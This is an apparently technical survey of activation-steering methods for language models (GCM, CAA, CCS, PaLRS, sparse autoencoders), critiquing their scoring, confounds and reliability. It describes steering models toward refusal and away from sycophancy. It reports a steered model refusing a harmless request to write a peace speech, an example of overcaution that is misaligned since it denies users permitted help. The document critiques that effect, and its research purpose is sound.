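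## One-word prompt changes scored by whole responses

Swapping activations between two responses doesn't work properly when their tokens don't line up. Swapping between two short prompts avoids this, but the usual score compares only two candidate next tokens. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems with Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), which swaps activations between prompts that differ in about one word, such as "verse" and "prose", and scores each swap with two long responses. They use these scores to choose which attention heads to steer.

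### From two prompts to a ranking of heads

In one pair, the original prompt is "Respond in prose" followed by "What is truth?", and the contrast prompt replaces "prose" with "verse". The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers both prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. This gives an original response in prose, $r_o$, and a contrast response in verse, $r_c$.
2. The experimenter saves each head's activations on the contrast prompt.
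3. The model reads the original prompt again, with one head's activations replaced by the saved ones.
4. The experimenter feeds in each saved response token by token (teacher forcing) and records the log-probability that the patched model gives it.
5. After doing this for every head and every pair, the experimenter ranks the heads and steers the top few percent.

The score for head $Z$, which the paper calls its indirect effect, is

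$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow z_c)$$

where $p_o$ is the original prompt, $z_o$ and $z_c$ are the head's activations on the two prompts, and $\pi$ is the model's probability for a response. This has the form of a preference margin, although the two responses were written for different prompts and nobody has labelled either as better.

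The formula does not subtract the unpatched margin. Suppose that margin is −60, and patching raises it to −45 for head A and −58 for head B. The formula scores the heads −45 and −58, although the margin changed by 15 and 2. Subtracting the unpatched margin would leave the ranking the same, but without that step you can't tell from a score alone whether patching the head had any effect.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, also sums log-probabilities over whole answers, but it rescales the result as in the Eiffel Tower example. GCM does not rescale, so a pair whose margin moves by 40 has ten times the influence of a pair whose margin moves by 4.

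### What the design controls

The two prompts match except at one token, so each activation replaces its counterpart in the other prompt. Any effect of the swap must come from the changed word. The saved activations come only from the prompt, so no token of a response receives an activation computed for a different response.

Scoring whole responses can detect a behaviour that no single token identifies, such as writing in verse. *Alignment is Localized* also used the margin between two responses, but its responses came from human-labelled data and could differ in many unknown ways. In GCM, the same model writes both responses, so a difference between authors can't explain the result.

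Patching only the prompt can understate the role of late heads, though. A head in the last layer, like the last MLP in a reward model, affects only the position where it writes. For such a head, the only prompt position that matters is the final one, which predicts the first token of the response. A late head that helps produce line breaks or rhymes further into a poem would therefore appear to have little effect.

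### Gradients and knock-outs

Activation patching requires separate runs for every head. A cheaper variant, attribution patching, estimates the change in the margin from its gradient:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(Z) = \nabla_z \log \frac{\pi(r_c \mid p_o)}{\pi(r_o \mid p_o)} \cdot (z_c - z_o)$$

The gradient measures how fast the margin changes as the head's activation changes, and the bracketed term is the size and direction of the swap. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for all the heads. The estimate is exact only if the margin changes linearly between the two activations.

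The paper prints the bracket as $z_o - z_c$, which would reverse every sign and rank the best heads last. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses the standard order, the inserted activation minus the one it replaces. The code probably has the right sign, since attribution patching did well in the GCM experiments.

The third variant is a knock-out (ablation to zero), which needs no activations from the contrast prompt:

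$$\mathrm{IE}_0(Z) = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow 0) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o, z_o \leftarrow 0)$$

A high score means that removing the head made verse more likely relative to prose. High scores therefore identify heads that support prose or suppress verse. A head that would carry the instruction "verse" may do nothing relevant when the prompt contains "prose", so removing it may reveal little.

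### Three tasks, three models

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues built 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks:

| Task | Original prompt | Contrast prompt | Behaviour to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Instructions to plant a flower | Instructions to plant a bomb | Declining to help |
| Sycophancy | "I love this haiku", then a request for a critique | "I hate this haiku", then the same request | Criticism instead of flattery |
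| Verse | Respond in prose | Respond in verse | Answering in verse |

The refusal pairs were written by hand, each with a different pair of words. The haiku pairs all use the same template, and GPT-4o wrote their questions, which have no objective answers. The models were Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B-DPO and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, all tuned with DPO.

GCM was compared with two baselines. One chose heads at random. The other trained a linear classifier (a probe) on each head's activation at the final token of the combined prompt and response, then ranked heads by how accurately their probes distinguished the two kinds of text. A fifth of the data was held out to measure accuracy. The probe baseline may be fairly weak, because if that means a fifth of 100 texts, accuracy was measured on 20 examples, and many heads could tie on a distinction as easy as verse against prose.

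The researchers steered the selected heads in three ways. They added a mean-difference direction, replaced the activations with their average on the contrast prompts (mean steering), or used ReFT to train a small edit to the activations. For each method, they tried 12 proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%, and 10 steering strengths.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the new responses. A response counted as a success only if it received top marks for showing the intended behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent. One human annotator agreed with these pass-or-fail judgments on 82–95% of examples, depending on the question.

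### How well the chosen heads worked

The table gives success rates averaged over all the proportions and strengths, including many settings that were too weak or too strong to work. The first three columns are averages of the paper's figures over the three models and three tasks.

| Heads chosen by | Mean difference | Mean steering | ReFT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
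| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knock-outs | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The gradient approximation did as well as full patching with far less compute. Both clearly outperformed the probes with mean-difference steering, but only slightly with the other two methods.

The verse task is the best test of a whole-response score. With mean-difference steering, heads chosen by activation patching averaged 0.36 on this task, against 0.15 for heads chosen by probes and 0.14 for random heads. But with mean steering, the probe-chosen heads scored higher than the patching-chosen heads in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13). The best heads for verse evidently depend on the steering method.

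Knock-outs did worse than random choice overall, though they beat the probes when steering used mean differences. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, a July 2025 workshop paper by the same team, had reported that all three variants consistently beat the baselines. The February 2026 paper makes that claim only for activation and attribution patching.

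The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of these two variants, based on 3,240 paired comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because they consist of 120 settings for each of 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, and the settings within a combination share the same 50 prompts. The advantage is more modest if each combination is counted once. Activation patching beat the probes in 18 combinations, tied in three and lost in six.

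### New prompts

With a well-chosen strength, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report success rates of at least 80% from steering no more than 5% of heads, except for refusal in SOLAR. However, they measured this on the same 50 prompts that they had used to choose the heads and calculate the steering vectors. They then tested mean-difference steering on prompts from other datasets:

| Task | Original 50 prompts, best setting | New prompts | Source of new prompts |
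|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64–96% | 40–80% | Everyday instructions |
| Sycophancy | 100% | 10–30% | Experts giving opinions on language research |
| Verse | 94–96% | 20–80% | Creative-writing prompts |

The ranges cover the three models, and the best settings use fewer than 10% of the heads. Sycophancy has by far the largest drop. Every pair in that task contained a haiku and the word "love" or "hate", so the intervention may have made the models harsher about haiku without much changing their general tendency to agree with users.

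The perfect score on the haiku is weak evidence about location, because steering a random 3% of heads could also reach 100%. Steering every head at once, without amplifying the vector, often worked about as well as steering the selected heads on both old and new prompts, but it sometimes made the responses less fluent or relevant.

The GCM variants that found the smallest sets of relevant heads also tended to cause the largest drops in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while gently steering all heads lowered scores very little. This result fits poorly with the word "surgical" in the title. The researchers revised the paper in April 2026, and Cheng and colleagues cite the later conference version as *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, which omits the word.

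### Length again

A patch that merely damages the model can score well on summed log-probabilities, as in the earlier example of summed margins. The paper describes the responses as 128 tokens long, and if they all were, general damage would affect both sums about equally. But its sample prose answer to "What is sorrow?" has only 31 words, and the researchers had asked GPT-4o for questions that could be answered in about 30.

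Every head is scored on the same two responses, so a fixed difference in their lengths doesn't change the ranking, but a patch that damages the model's output can. If a patch makes every token slightly less likely, it lowers the probability of a 128-token prose answer more than that of a 40-token poem, so the head rises in the ranking even though it has nothing to do with verse. Knock-outs are the most likely to have this effect, since zeroing a head is more disruptive than giving it a value from a nearly identical prompt.

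The paper doesn't report a ranking by average log-probability per token, which would be an easy check. The judge's fluency test screens out bad text produced by steering, but it is applied after the ranking, so it can't correct it.

### How much the opening counts

When the model scores the poem, it predicts each token with the poem's earlier tokens in its context. By the third line, those tokens provide plenty of evidence that the text is verse, with or without the patch, so the patch may matter mainly at the beginning.

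For instance, a patch might raise the log-probability of the first token by 8 and of each of the next 127 tokens by 0.01. The total gain is 9.27, and 86% of it comes from the first token. The whole-response score would then differ little from a first-token score.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that such a signal can be spread unevenly across a response. They compared runs of Gemma 2 2B with and without a steering vector for refusal, using the same prompt and response in both. The most likely next token differed between the runs at about 40,000 of 153,896 response positions, but the full probability distributions differed greatly at only 2,423 (1.6%). A circuit found from those 2,423 positions reproduced the effect of steering only marginally less well than circuits found from many more.

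They don't report where these positions lie. In a separate experiment, though, they trained steering vectors on 512-token responses and got significantly better results when they used only the first 64 tokens. They attribute this to refusal usually appearing early in the response.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) similarly found that, across three models and four families of tasks, the strongest steering signals came from states in which the model was about to produce or continue the target behaviour. Including continuation allows for useful signals later in a response. The first few words may settle whether a response is a refusal, but a model writing a poem can return to prose at every line.

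Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't break their scores down by token position. They also leave open whether scoring a single token would identify the same heads as scoring a long response, so their results don't establish that scoring the whole response was necessary. Ranking the heads once by the first token alone, and once with the first ten tokens left out, would largely answer this. Neither ranking requires new patched runs, because the model already computes a log-probability for every token.

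Cheng and colleagues instead take, at each position, the logit of the steered model's top token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top token. They exclude positions where the two top tokens are the same and average over the rest. Longer responses therefore don't automatically score higher, and tokens that steering doesn't change don't dilute the score. A few extreme positions can still dominate the average.

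### Saved responses and new ones

A GCM score is specific to the two texts being compared. An attention head might make one poem about time more likely because it favours words such as "river" and "silent", without having any general role in writing verse.

The steering experiments are a good check on whether GCM selected heads that only favour the wording of the saved poems. The models write new responses in these experiments, and the judge looks for verse of any kind, so such heads should do no better than random ones. With mean-difference steering, the selected heads did far better.

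But the check tests groups of heads using vectors amplified up to ten times their original size, whereas the ranking comes from patching one head at a time. Success shows that the selected heads are good places to intervene, but not how much each one contributes when the model writes verse normally.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain why the two can differ. They show that the effect measured by patching one component includes its interactions with other components, so it depends on their states. In GPT-2's name-prediction circuit, these interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. Ranking heads one by one can therefore miss heads that have an effect only when they act together, as in an AND circuit.

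They also prove that the interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. This favours GCM's prompts, because changing one word should usually move a head's activation less than changing the whole text. Steering at ten times the normal strength removes this advantage.

### Bombs and flowers

The refusal pairs change the topic along with the expected reply. The model wrote one response to a request about a bomb and the other to a request about a flower. A head that carries only the noun could make text about explosives more likely and text about soil less likely, and so get a high score even if it had no influence on whether the model refuses. The verse and haiku pairs largely avoid this problem because both responses in a pair discuss the same question or poem.

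The new prompts provide a partial check. Steering still produced refusals for 40–80% of these everyday instructions, which have nothing to do with bombs, so the selected heads must affect more than the noun. However, the judge used a lenient test, assessing whether the steered response showed more hesitation than the original, and the researchers acknowledge that in several "refusals" the model hesitated and then answered.

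Even a real refusal could have come from a change in how the model represented the request. In one of the paper's samples, a steered model declines to write a speech promoting peace, saying it might appear to glorify violence. The model seems to be treating a harmless request as harmful. The paper's causal diagram for this task also includes a harmfulness variable between the prompt and the response. Cheng and colleagues found words related to both harm and refusal when they examined how attention heads process their steering vectors.

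A better pair of responses could use the kind of refusal found in their training data. They obtained refusals of harmless requests by telling the model to treat the question as dangerous and refuse. GCM could score a refusal of this kind, such as one declining to explain how to plant a flower, against ordinary planting instructions. A head that carries only the noun "bomb" would then gain little, but heads that mark a request as dangerous could still score well because the patched activations would come from the bomb prompt.

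## Average activation differences from answer pairs

GCM selected attention heads to steer based on their causal effect, but the vectors it added to those heads were often plain averages of activation differences. Many researchers skip the search for heads and add one average to the whole residual stream at a single layer. Whether this changes the intended behaviour depends mostly on the pairs used to compute the average.

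### One question with two answers

The best-known version is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. CAA averages over hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from any one pair, while an earlier method used the difference between two prompts.

Each pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two options, one of which shows the behaviour under study. For sycophancy, a (made-up) question might ask whether to (A) agree with a user who says that the Moon is bigger than the Earth or (B) correct them. The procedure is:

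1. Append "A" to the question, run the model, and save the residual stream at the letter in one middle layer.
2. Do the same with "B".
3. Subtract the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it.
4. Average these differences over all the questions.
5. While the model writes a new response, add a multiple of the average at the same layer, at every position after the prompt.

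The last step changes an activation $h$ to $h + \lambda d$, where $d$ is the mean-difference direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A negative $\lambda$ should reduce the behaviour.

Answer pairs have a big advantage over ordinary preference pairs because the two texts are identical until the last token. They have the same length and layout, and both activations come from the same position. Any difference between the activations must come from the letter or from what the model computes about the option it stands for. The drawback is that the letter always differs along with the option.

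### What balancing the letters cancels

Let $b$ be the part of the difference that reflects the behaviour, and $t$ the part that reflects having "A" rather than "B" as the last token. If A is the answer with the behaviour, the difference is $b + t$. If B is, the difference is $b - t$. With equal numbers of each, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b + t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - t) = b$$

If A were the matching answer in 70% of the questions, the average would be $b + 0.4t$, and steering would also push the model towards the letter A. Experimenters therefore randomise which letter marks the matching answer.

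Balancing removes $t$ from the vector, but the vector can still affect the letters. Suppose that adding $b$ raises the logit of the matching answer by $g$ relative to the other answer, because of what the answers mean. Suppose that it also raises the logit of "A" by $c$ relative to "B", whatever the question is. The total effect is then $g + c$ when A matches and $g - c$ when B matches. With $g = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$:

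| Matching answer | Effect of steering |
|---|---|
| A | +1.3 |
| B | −0.3 |
| Average | +0.5 |

Steering looks successful on average, yet it pushes the answers to half of the questions in the wrong direction. The procedure does not force $c$ to be zero, because the vector $b$ is whatever the two groups of differences have in common, and the later layers may convert some of that into a preference for one letter.

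### Forty datasets and two models

In the first large test of the reliability of contrastive activation addition (CAA), *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 datasets covering personality traits, sycophancy, truthfulness and risky behaviours. They used two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each test question, they measured the logit of the answer matching the behaviour minus that of the other answer at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven points. A negative slope means that increasing the strength shifts the model towards the other answer.

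Steerability varied widely, even between questions about the same behaviour. On several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which can hide this variation.

Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters, and the words "Yes" and "No" where the options used them, but the models were still easier to steer towards some answers than others. "Yes" was generally easier than "No", but neither A nor B was consistently easier. For example, one model was easier to steer towards B on a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and towards A on one about self-awareness.

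The measured change is $g + c$ in one case and $g - c$ in the other. Correcting for a model's usual preference between letters would not remove this difference. That preference is present even without steering, so it cancels when the experimenter measures a change.

The letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explain much of the variation in steerability for some datasets, but most of the variation in others remains unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent some of these behaviours as a single direction, or may treat one dataset as several behaviours. The same datasets also tended to have high or low steerability in both models, so the pairs seem to matter more than the model.

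The effect of steering also varies with the model's state beforehand. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that CAA adds the same vector however strongly the model already shows the behaviour. If one prompt puts the model at 0.2 along a refusal direction and another puts it at 0.8, adding 0.5 takes them to 0.7 and 1.3. The same steering strength can therefore produce different behaviour on the two prompts.

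Tan and colleagues also tested vectors built with ordinary prompts on prompts in which the system message or the user asked for more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that had worked before usually still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This is inconvenient, because people usually want steering for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

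### Whether the differences agree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training activations that would let an experimenter spot a bad vector before using it. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, each with 250 training questions and 500 test questions. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

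They also tried seven ways of building the pairs. In some, they appended an answer, as in CAA. In others, they left out the answer, used an instruction or five worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and read the activation at the end of the prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best.

Even with the same questions, two ways of building the pairs often gave quite different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. Repeating one method with new samples of the same type gave nearly the same vector (cosine similarity above 0.99 with 200 to 500 samples), so using more pairs would not make the methods agree.

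The best predictors of success came from the geometry of the differences. One is how closely the individual differences point in the direction of their average. Scale each difference to length 1, call it $u_i$, and let $\bar{u}$ be the average of the $n$ scaled differences. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(u_i, \bar{u}) = \lVert \bar{u} \rVert, \qquad \lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho$$

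where $\rho$ is the average cosine between two different pairs. With 250 pairs and $\rho = 0.25$, the average cosine with the mean is about 0.50. If the differences have nothing in common ($\rho = 0$), it is about 0.06. It stays slightly above zero only because each difference contributes to its own average. (CAA doesn't scale the differences first, so longer ones count for more.)

Braun and colleagues found that datasets with closer agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The other predictor was how well the activations for matching answers separated from those for non-matching answers. To measure this, they drew a line through the two groups' averages and projected every activation onto it. The groups formed tight clusters with no overlap in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

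These checks take little compute and are worth running before any steering experiment, but they can't distinguish a behaviour from a consistent confound. If every matching answer were also longer than its partner, the differences could agree closely and the groups could separate cleanly because of length. CAA's pairs largely prevent this by ending in a single letter, whereas pairs of whole responses can still differ in length.

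*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis released online in 2026, extends the geometric argument, concluding that steering fails because one fixed direction is too simple to approximate models' possibly non-linear representations of many behaviours. That would explain why some differences point in different directions. But this would also happen if a dataset mixed two behaviours, each with its own effective direction, or if answers were badly labelled. Grouping questions with similar differences and building a vector for each group would help to separate these explanations. If the group vectors worked reliably, the problem would be the mixture in the dataset.

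### A planted topic

Nobody knows exactly which confounds the pairs in these datasets contain. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as fishing terms and references to islands, and grouped the examples into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

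They compared the plain mean difference with three alternatives. The grand-mean difference subtracts the mean of all the concepts' averages from the target concept's average, whereas CAA subtracts the average of one reference set. An "oracle" starts from the grand-mean difference and deletes the planted topic direction, which the experimenters know. Their own method, CCS, is designed to remove the topic without using information about what it is. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency.

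| Method | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean difference | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | | 0.583 | 0 (by construction) |

The skew lowered the grand-mean difference's score by 46%, compared with only 12% for CCS. The difference vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction ($0.849^2 \approx 0.72$). Removing that component brought the score back to slightly above its original level, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

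The 46% figure is for the grand-mean difference. Xenos and colleagues don't give one for the plain mean difference in their discussion of the test, but that method should have much the same weakness because it also starts from the average of the skewed examples. Subtracting a reference set removes the topic only if that set has the same skew. In the main AxBench comparison, which had no planted skew, the plain mean difference scored 0.36 to 0.47 points below CCS across three models. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, it scored 0.48 and CCS scored 0.84. Applying the CCS filter to the plain mean difference raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36 points, so even the natural data contained a good deal worth removing.

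The filter works by comparing how activations spread out. For each concept $c$, it computes a scatter matrix $S_c$, which records how far that concept's activations lie from the grand mean in every direction. It then forms

$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r \cdot \text{average of } S_c \text{ over the other concepts}$$

where $r$ is a weight, and keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the top few eigenvectors of $A$. These are directions in which the target's activations spread out more than those of other concepts. Topic varies within every concept, so the filter tends to discard it.

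This is less certain to work for preference pairs, which have only two classes. The chosen and rejected averages lie on opposite sides of their grand mean, at the same distance, so if $r = 1$, the gap between them contributes equally to both scatter matrices and cancels from $A$. This leaves only the difference between the variation within the chosen responses and the variation within the rejected ones, which may have little to do with preference. In AxBench, adding five to ten other concepts improved the results markedly over using only a set of examples without the concept. For preference data, one could add sets of long and short responses, or formal and casual ones. However, CCS also did well on TruthfulQA, which contrasts true and false answers, so it may still work with only one main contrast.

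### Averages from whole responses

*Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) builds its directions from whole chosen and rejected responses, which can contain differences in quality that a single letter can't. The paper's method, PaLRS, uses only 100 preference pairs, sampled at random from a mathematics or code dataset.

The model reads each response without the question it answers. The researchers save the residual stream at the template tokens that follow, the fixed markers that end a message and prepare the model to reply. For each marker and each layer from 30% to 90% of the way through the network, they average the activations for the chosen responses and subtract the average for the rejected ones. They select one of these differences, rescale it, and add it to the residual stream at the layer it came from while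 the model answers new questions.

Every response ends with the same markers, whatever its length, so reading activations there solves the alignment problem from the patching experiments. But the activation at a marker summarises the whole response, so it can carry information about length, layout and tone as well as correctness.

Leaving out the question makes this worse. La Cava and Tagarelli omit it to avoid diluting the signal from the responses. But a model given only "The answer is 42" can't determine whether 42 is right. It can still detect a contradiction in the working, or use the question if the response repeats it. Otherwise, the response gives it more information about style than about correctness.

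They support the method by noting that chosen and rejected activations are some distance apart but have fairly small angles between them, and infer that the differences point in a consistent direction. That doesn't follow. For example, if one pair has a chosen activation of (10, 1) and a rejected one of (10, −1), and another pair has the reverse, the angle within each pair is only about 11 degrees, but the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which average to zero. Showing a consistent direction requires comparing the differences with each other, as Braun and colleagues did.

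PaLRS also uses an odd rule to select a direction. It picks the candidate $r$ with the largest $|r \cdot \mu^{+}|$, where $\mu^{+}$ is the average chosen activation at the same layer. This favours large differences parallel to $\mu^{+}$. If a difference were exactly parallel, the chosen and rejected averages would lie along the same line and differ only in size or sign. The rule also favours layers with larger activations. It doesn't measure how well a direction separates chosen from rejected responses.

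### Results in mathematics and code

Despite these doubts, the directions improved the scores of all five models on their target task. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and HumanEval contains programming problems. Both scores are fractions of problems solved, measured on shortened versions of the benchmarks:

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | Maths direction | Code direction | HumanEval, unsteered | Maths direction | Code direction |
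|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

La Cava and Tagarelli report average relative gains of about 14% in mathematics and 22% in code. Some large relative gains are small in absolute terms. For example, Mistral's 53% improvement in code is a rise from 0.15 to 0.23. On five general benchmarks, average scores changed by about 1% or less in four of the models, but Llama 3.2 3B lost up to 3.2%.

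The results don't show that the models became better at reasoning. For OLMo, the code direction improved mathematics slightly more than the mathematics direction did. Both directions might make the model write out more steps, or give its final answer in the format the scoring program expects. But the directions are not interchangeable, because the code direction lowered the mathematics score in the two smaller Llama models.

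A direction with the same norm built from shuffled labels would show how much of the gain an arbitrary change of that size can produce. One built from long and short correct answers would show how much comes from answer length. La Cava and Tagarelli report neither control. They also present the best configuration for each model and acknowledge that they found their data subsets and strengths by a heuristic search. If they ran that search on the same problems they used for testing, some of the improvement is due to chance.

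When both methods used the same 100 pairs, PaLRS also beat DPO by an average of 10.4% in mathematics and took about a tenth of the time (31 seconds compared with 300 for Llama 3.2 3B). However, developers normally run DPO on thousands of pairs, so this comparison is relevant to people with very little data and doesn't show that steering can replace ordinary preference training.

The steering strength also needs tuning. PaLRS rescales the direction to the length of the average activation for chosen answers, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Every model showed signs of too much steering at that strength. Mistral and Llama 3.2 1B already showed them at 0.4 to 0.6, while some others still benefited at 0.6 to 0.8.

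### Separate centres before preference training

If a hundred pairs can produce a useful direction, models may already represent something related to preference before preference training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026) tested this at several stages of training. The paper covers Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and uses three standard preference datasets, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar.

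The averages, or centroids, of the chosen and rejected activations were already apart in pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the distance between them grew by up to 40%. The researchers also trained linear probes to tell which response in a pair was the chosen one, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the range over three models:

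| Dataset | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7–61.5% | 57.7–61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 60.2–62.6% | 60.0–62.8% |
| Nectar | 75.3–79.0% | 76.3–80.4% |

Preference training barely changed these accuracies, but the choice of dataset changed them a lot. People agree with each other only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, so a probe can't do much better there. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe captures a real preference signal, but a crude cue such as length could also reach 60%.

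The reported separations between the centroids are very large, with Cohen's $d$ (the gap between two averages divided by the spread within each group) ranging from 2.63 to 3.75. These figures are hard to reconcile with the probes' accuracy. If two bell-shaped groups with equal spread were that far apart along one direction, a linear classifier could classify 91–97% of individual responses correctly. The probes did far worse, and were 5 to 15 points less accurate on individual responses than on pairs. The calculation of $d$ used thousands of dimensions at once, which can add together many small, meaningless gaps. Recalculating $d$ with shuffled labels would show how much of it is noise.

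A separate experiment ruled out the possibility that the separation in pretrained models came from seeing the labels during training. It used Llama 2, which was released four months before Nectar, and the probe still reached 78.3%.

Preference training sometimes weakened the separation. PRISM is a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. When the researchers grouped its conversations by the users' location and age, the groups had distinct centroids in pretrained models but much weaker separation, or none, in the tuned versions. The researchers suggest that tuning on one population's preferences makes models worse at recognising another's. Tuning might also remove stylistic differences that happened to correlate with the labels in PRISM.

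### Why shuffled labels rule out only chance

When the researchers shuffled the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, the centroids merged. This shows only that the real labels are related to something in the activations.

Suppose the difference between the two responses in a pair is $q + \ell$, where $q$ reflects quality and $\ell$ reflects the extra length of the chosen response. With the correct labels, the average is $q + \ell$. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its difference into $-(q + \ell)$. If a random half of the pairs are swapped, the average is

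$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q + \ell) - \tfrac{1}{2}(q + \ell) = 0$$

This happens even if $q$ is zero and the labels reflect only length. If chosen responses average 200 tokens and rejected ones 150, both groups average about 175 after shuffling. Shuffling also evens out differences in tone, layout, and which model wrote the response. Because it removes every difference at once, this control can't show which one was responsible.

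Balancing the letters in CAA is more informative because it reverses $t$ and leaves $b$ alone. The equivalent for length would be a set of pairs in which the chosen response is longer half of the time and shorter the other half, by similar amounts. The average would then be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q + \ell) + \tfrac{1}{2}(q - \ell) = q$$

If the centroids stayed apart, length would no longer be a good explanation. Style would need balancing too, which is harder because it can't be reduced to one number.

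Length seems to matter in these datasets. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probes' mistakes were concentrated in pairs of similar length. The researchers suggest that people's preferences are most subjective in those pairs, but a probe that relied on length would also fail on them. On Nectar, where the probes were most accurate, the mistakes involved pairs whose responses differed in length. The researchers attribute this to the dataset and suggest training on a length-controlled subset in future work. A simpler first step would be to measure the accuracy of always picking the longer response (or always the shorter, if that does better). If this rule reached 75% on Nectar, the probe's accuracy there would be much less impressive.

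The probes are still useful for labelling data. The researchers trained a probe on 500 human labels, used it to label 50,000 more pairs from HH-RLHF, and ran DPO on the result. In four of five models, this beat running DPO on the 500 labelled pairs alone, so the probe learned something that helps predict the labels. The test doesn't identify what, especially since another language model judged most of the results and such judges often favour longer answers.

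The averaged vector doesn't identify the property either, though comparing sparse features can suggest candidates. Even a well-balanced set of pairs would still have the problem that Tan and colleagues found with letters. Removing length from the average doesn't guarantee that steering will work equally well on long and short responses, so an experimenter would still need to test each separately.

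## Chosen and rejected responses compared feature by feature

An averaged direction merges every systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses into one vector. A sparse autoencoder can split the same activations into thousands of features, many of which match something a person can name, such as bold text or an apology. Comparing the two responses feature by feature gives a long list of possible reasons why one was chosen over the other.

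### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training favours an accurate copy $\hat{h}$, while $\phi$ or a penalty keeps nearly all entries in $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature. Since only a few features are active on any one token, researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it detects. Another language model usually writes the guess, which may be wrong or too narrow. One concept can also be split across several features, for example one for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX.

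*Anatomy of Post-Training* uses an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which around 128 are active on an average token. The researchers trained it on activations from Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The main text and appendix give different layers for the SAE (24 and 20, respectively) and different descriptions of its training text. Because one concept can be split across several features, the researchers grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 clusters.

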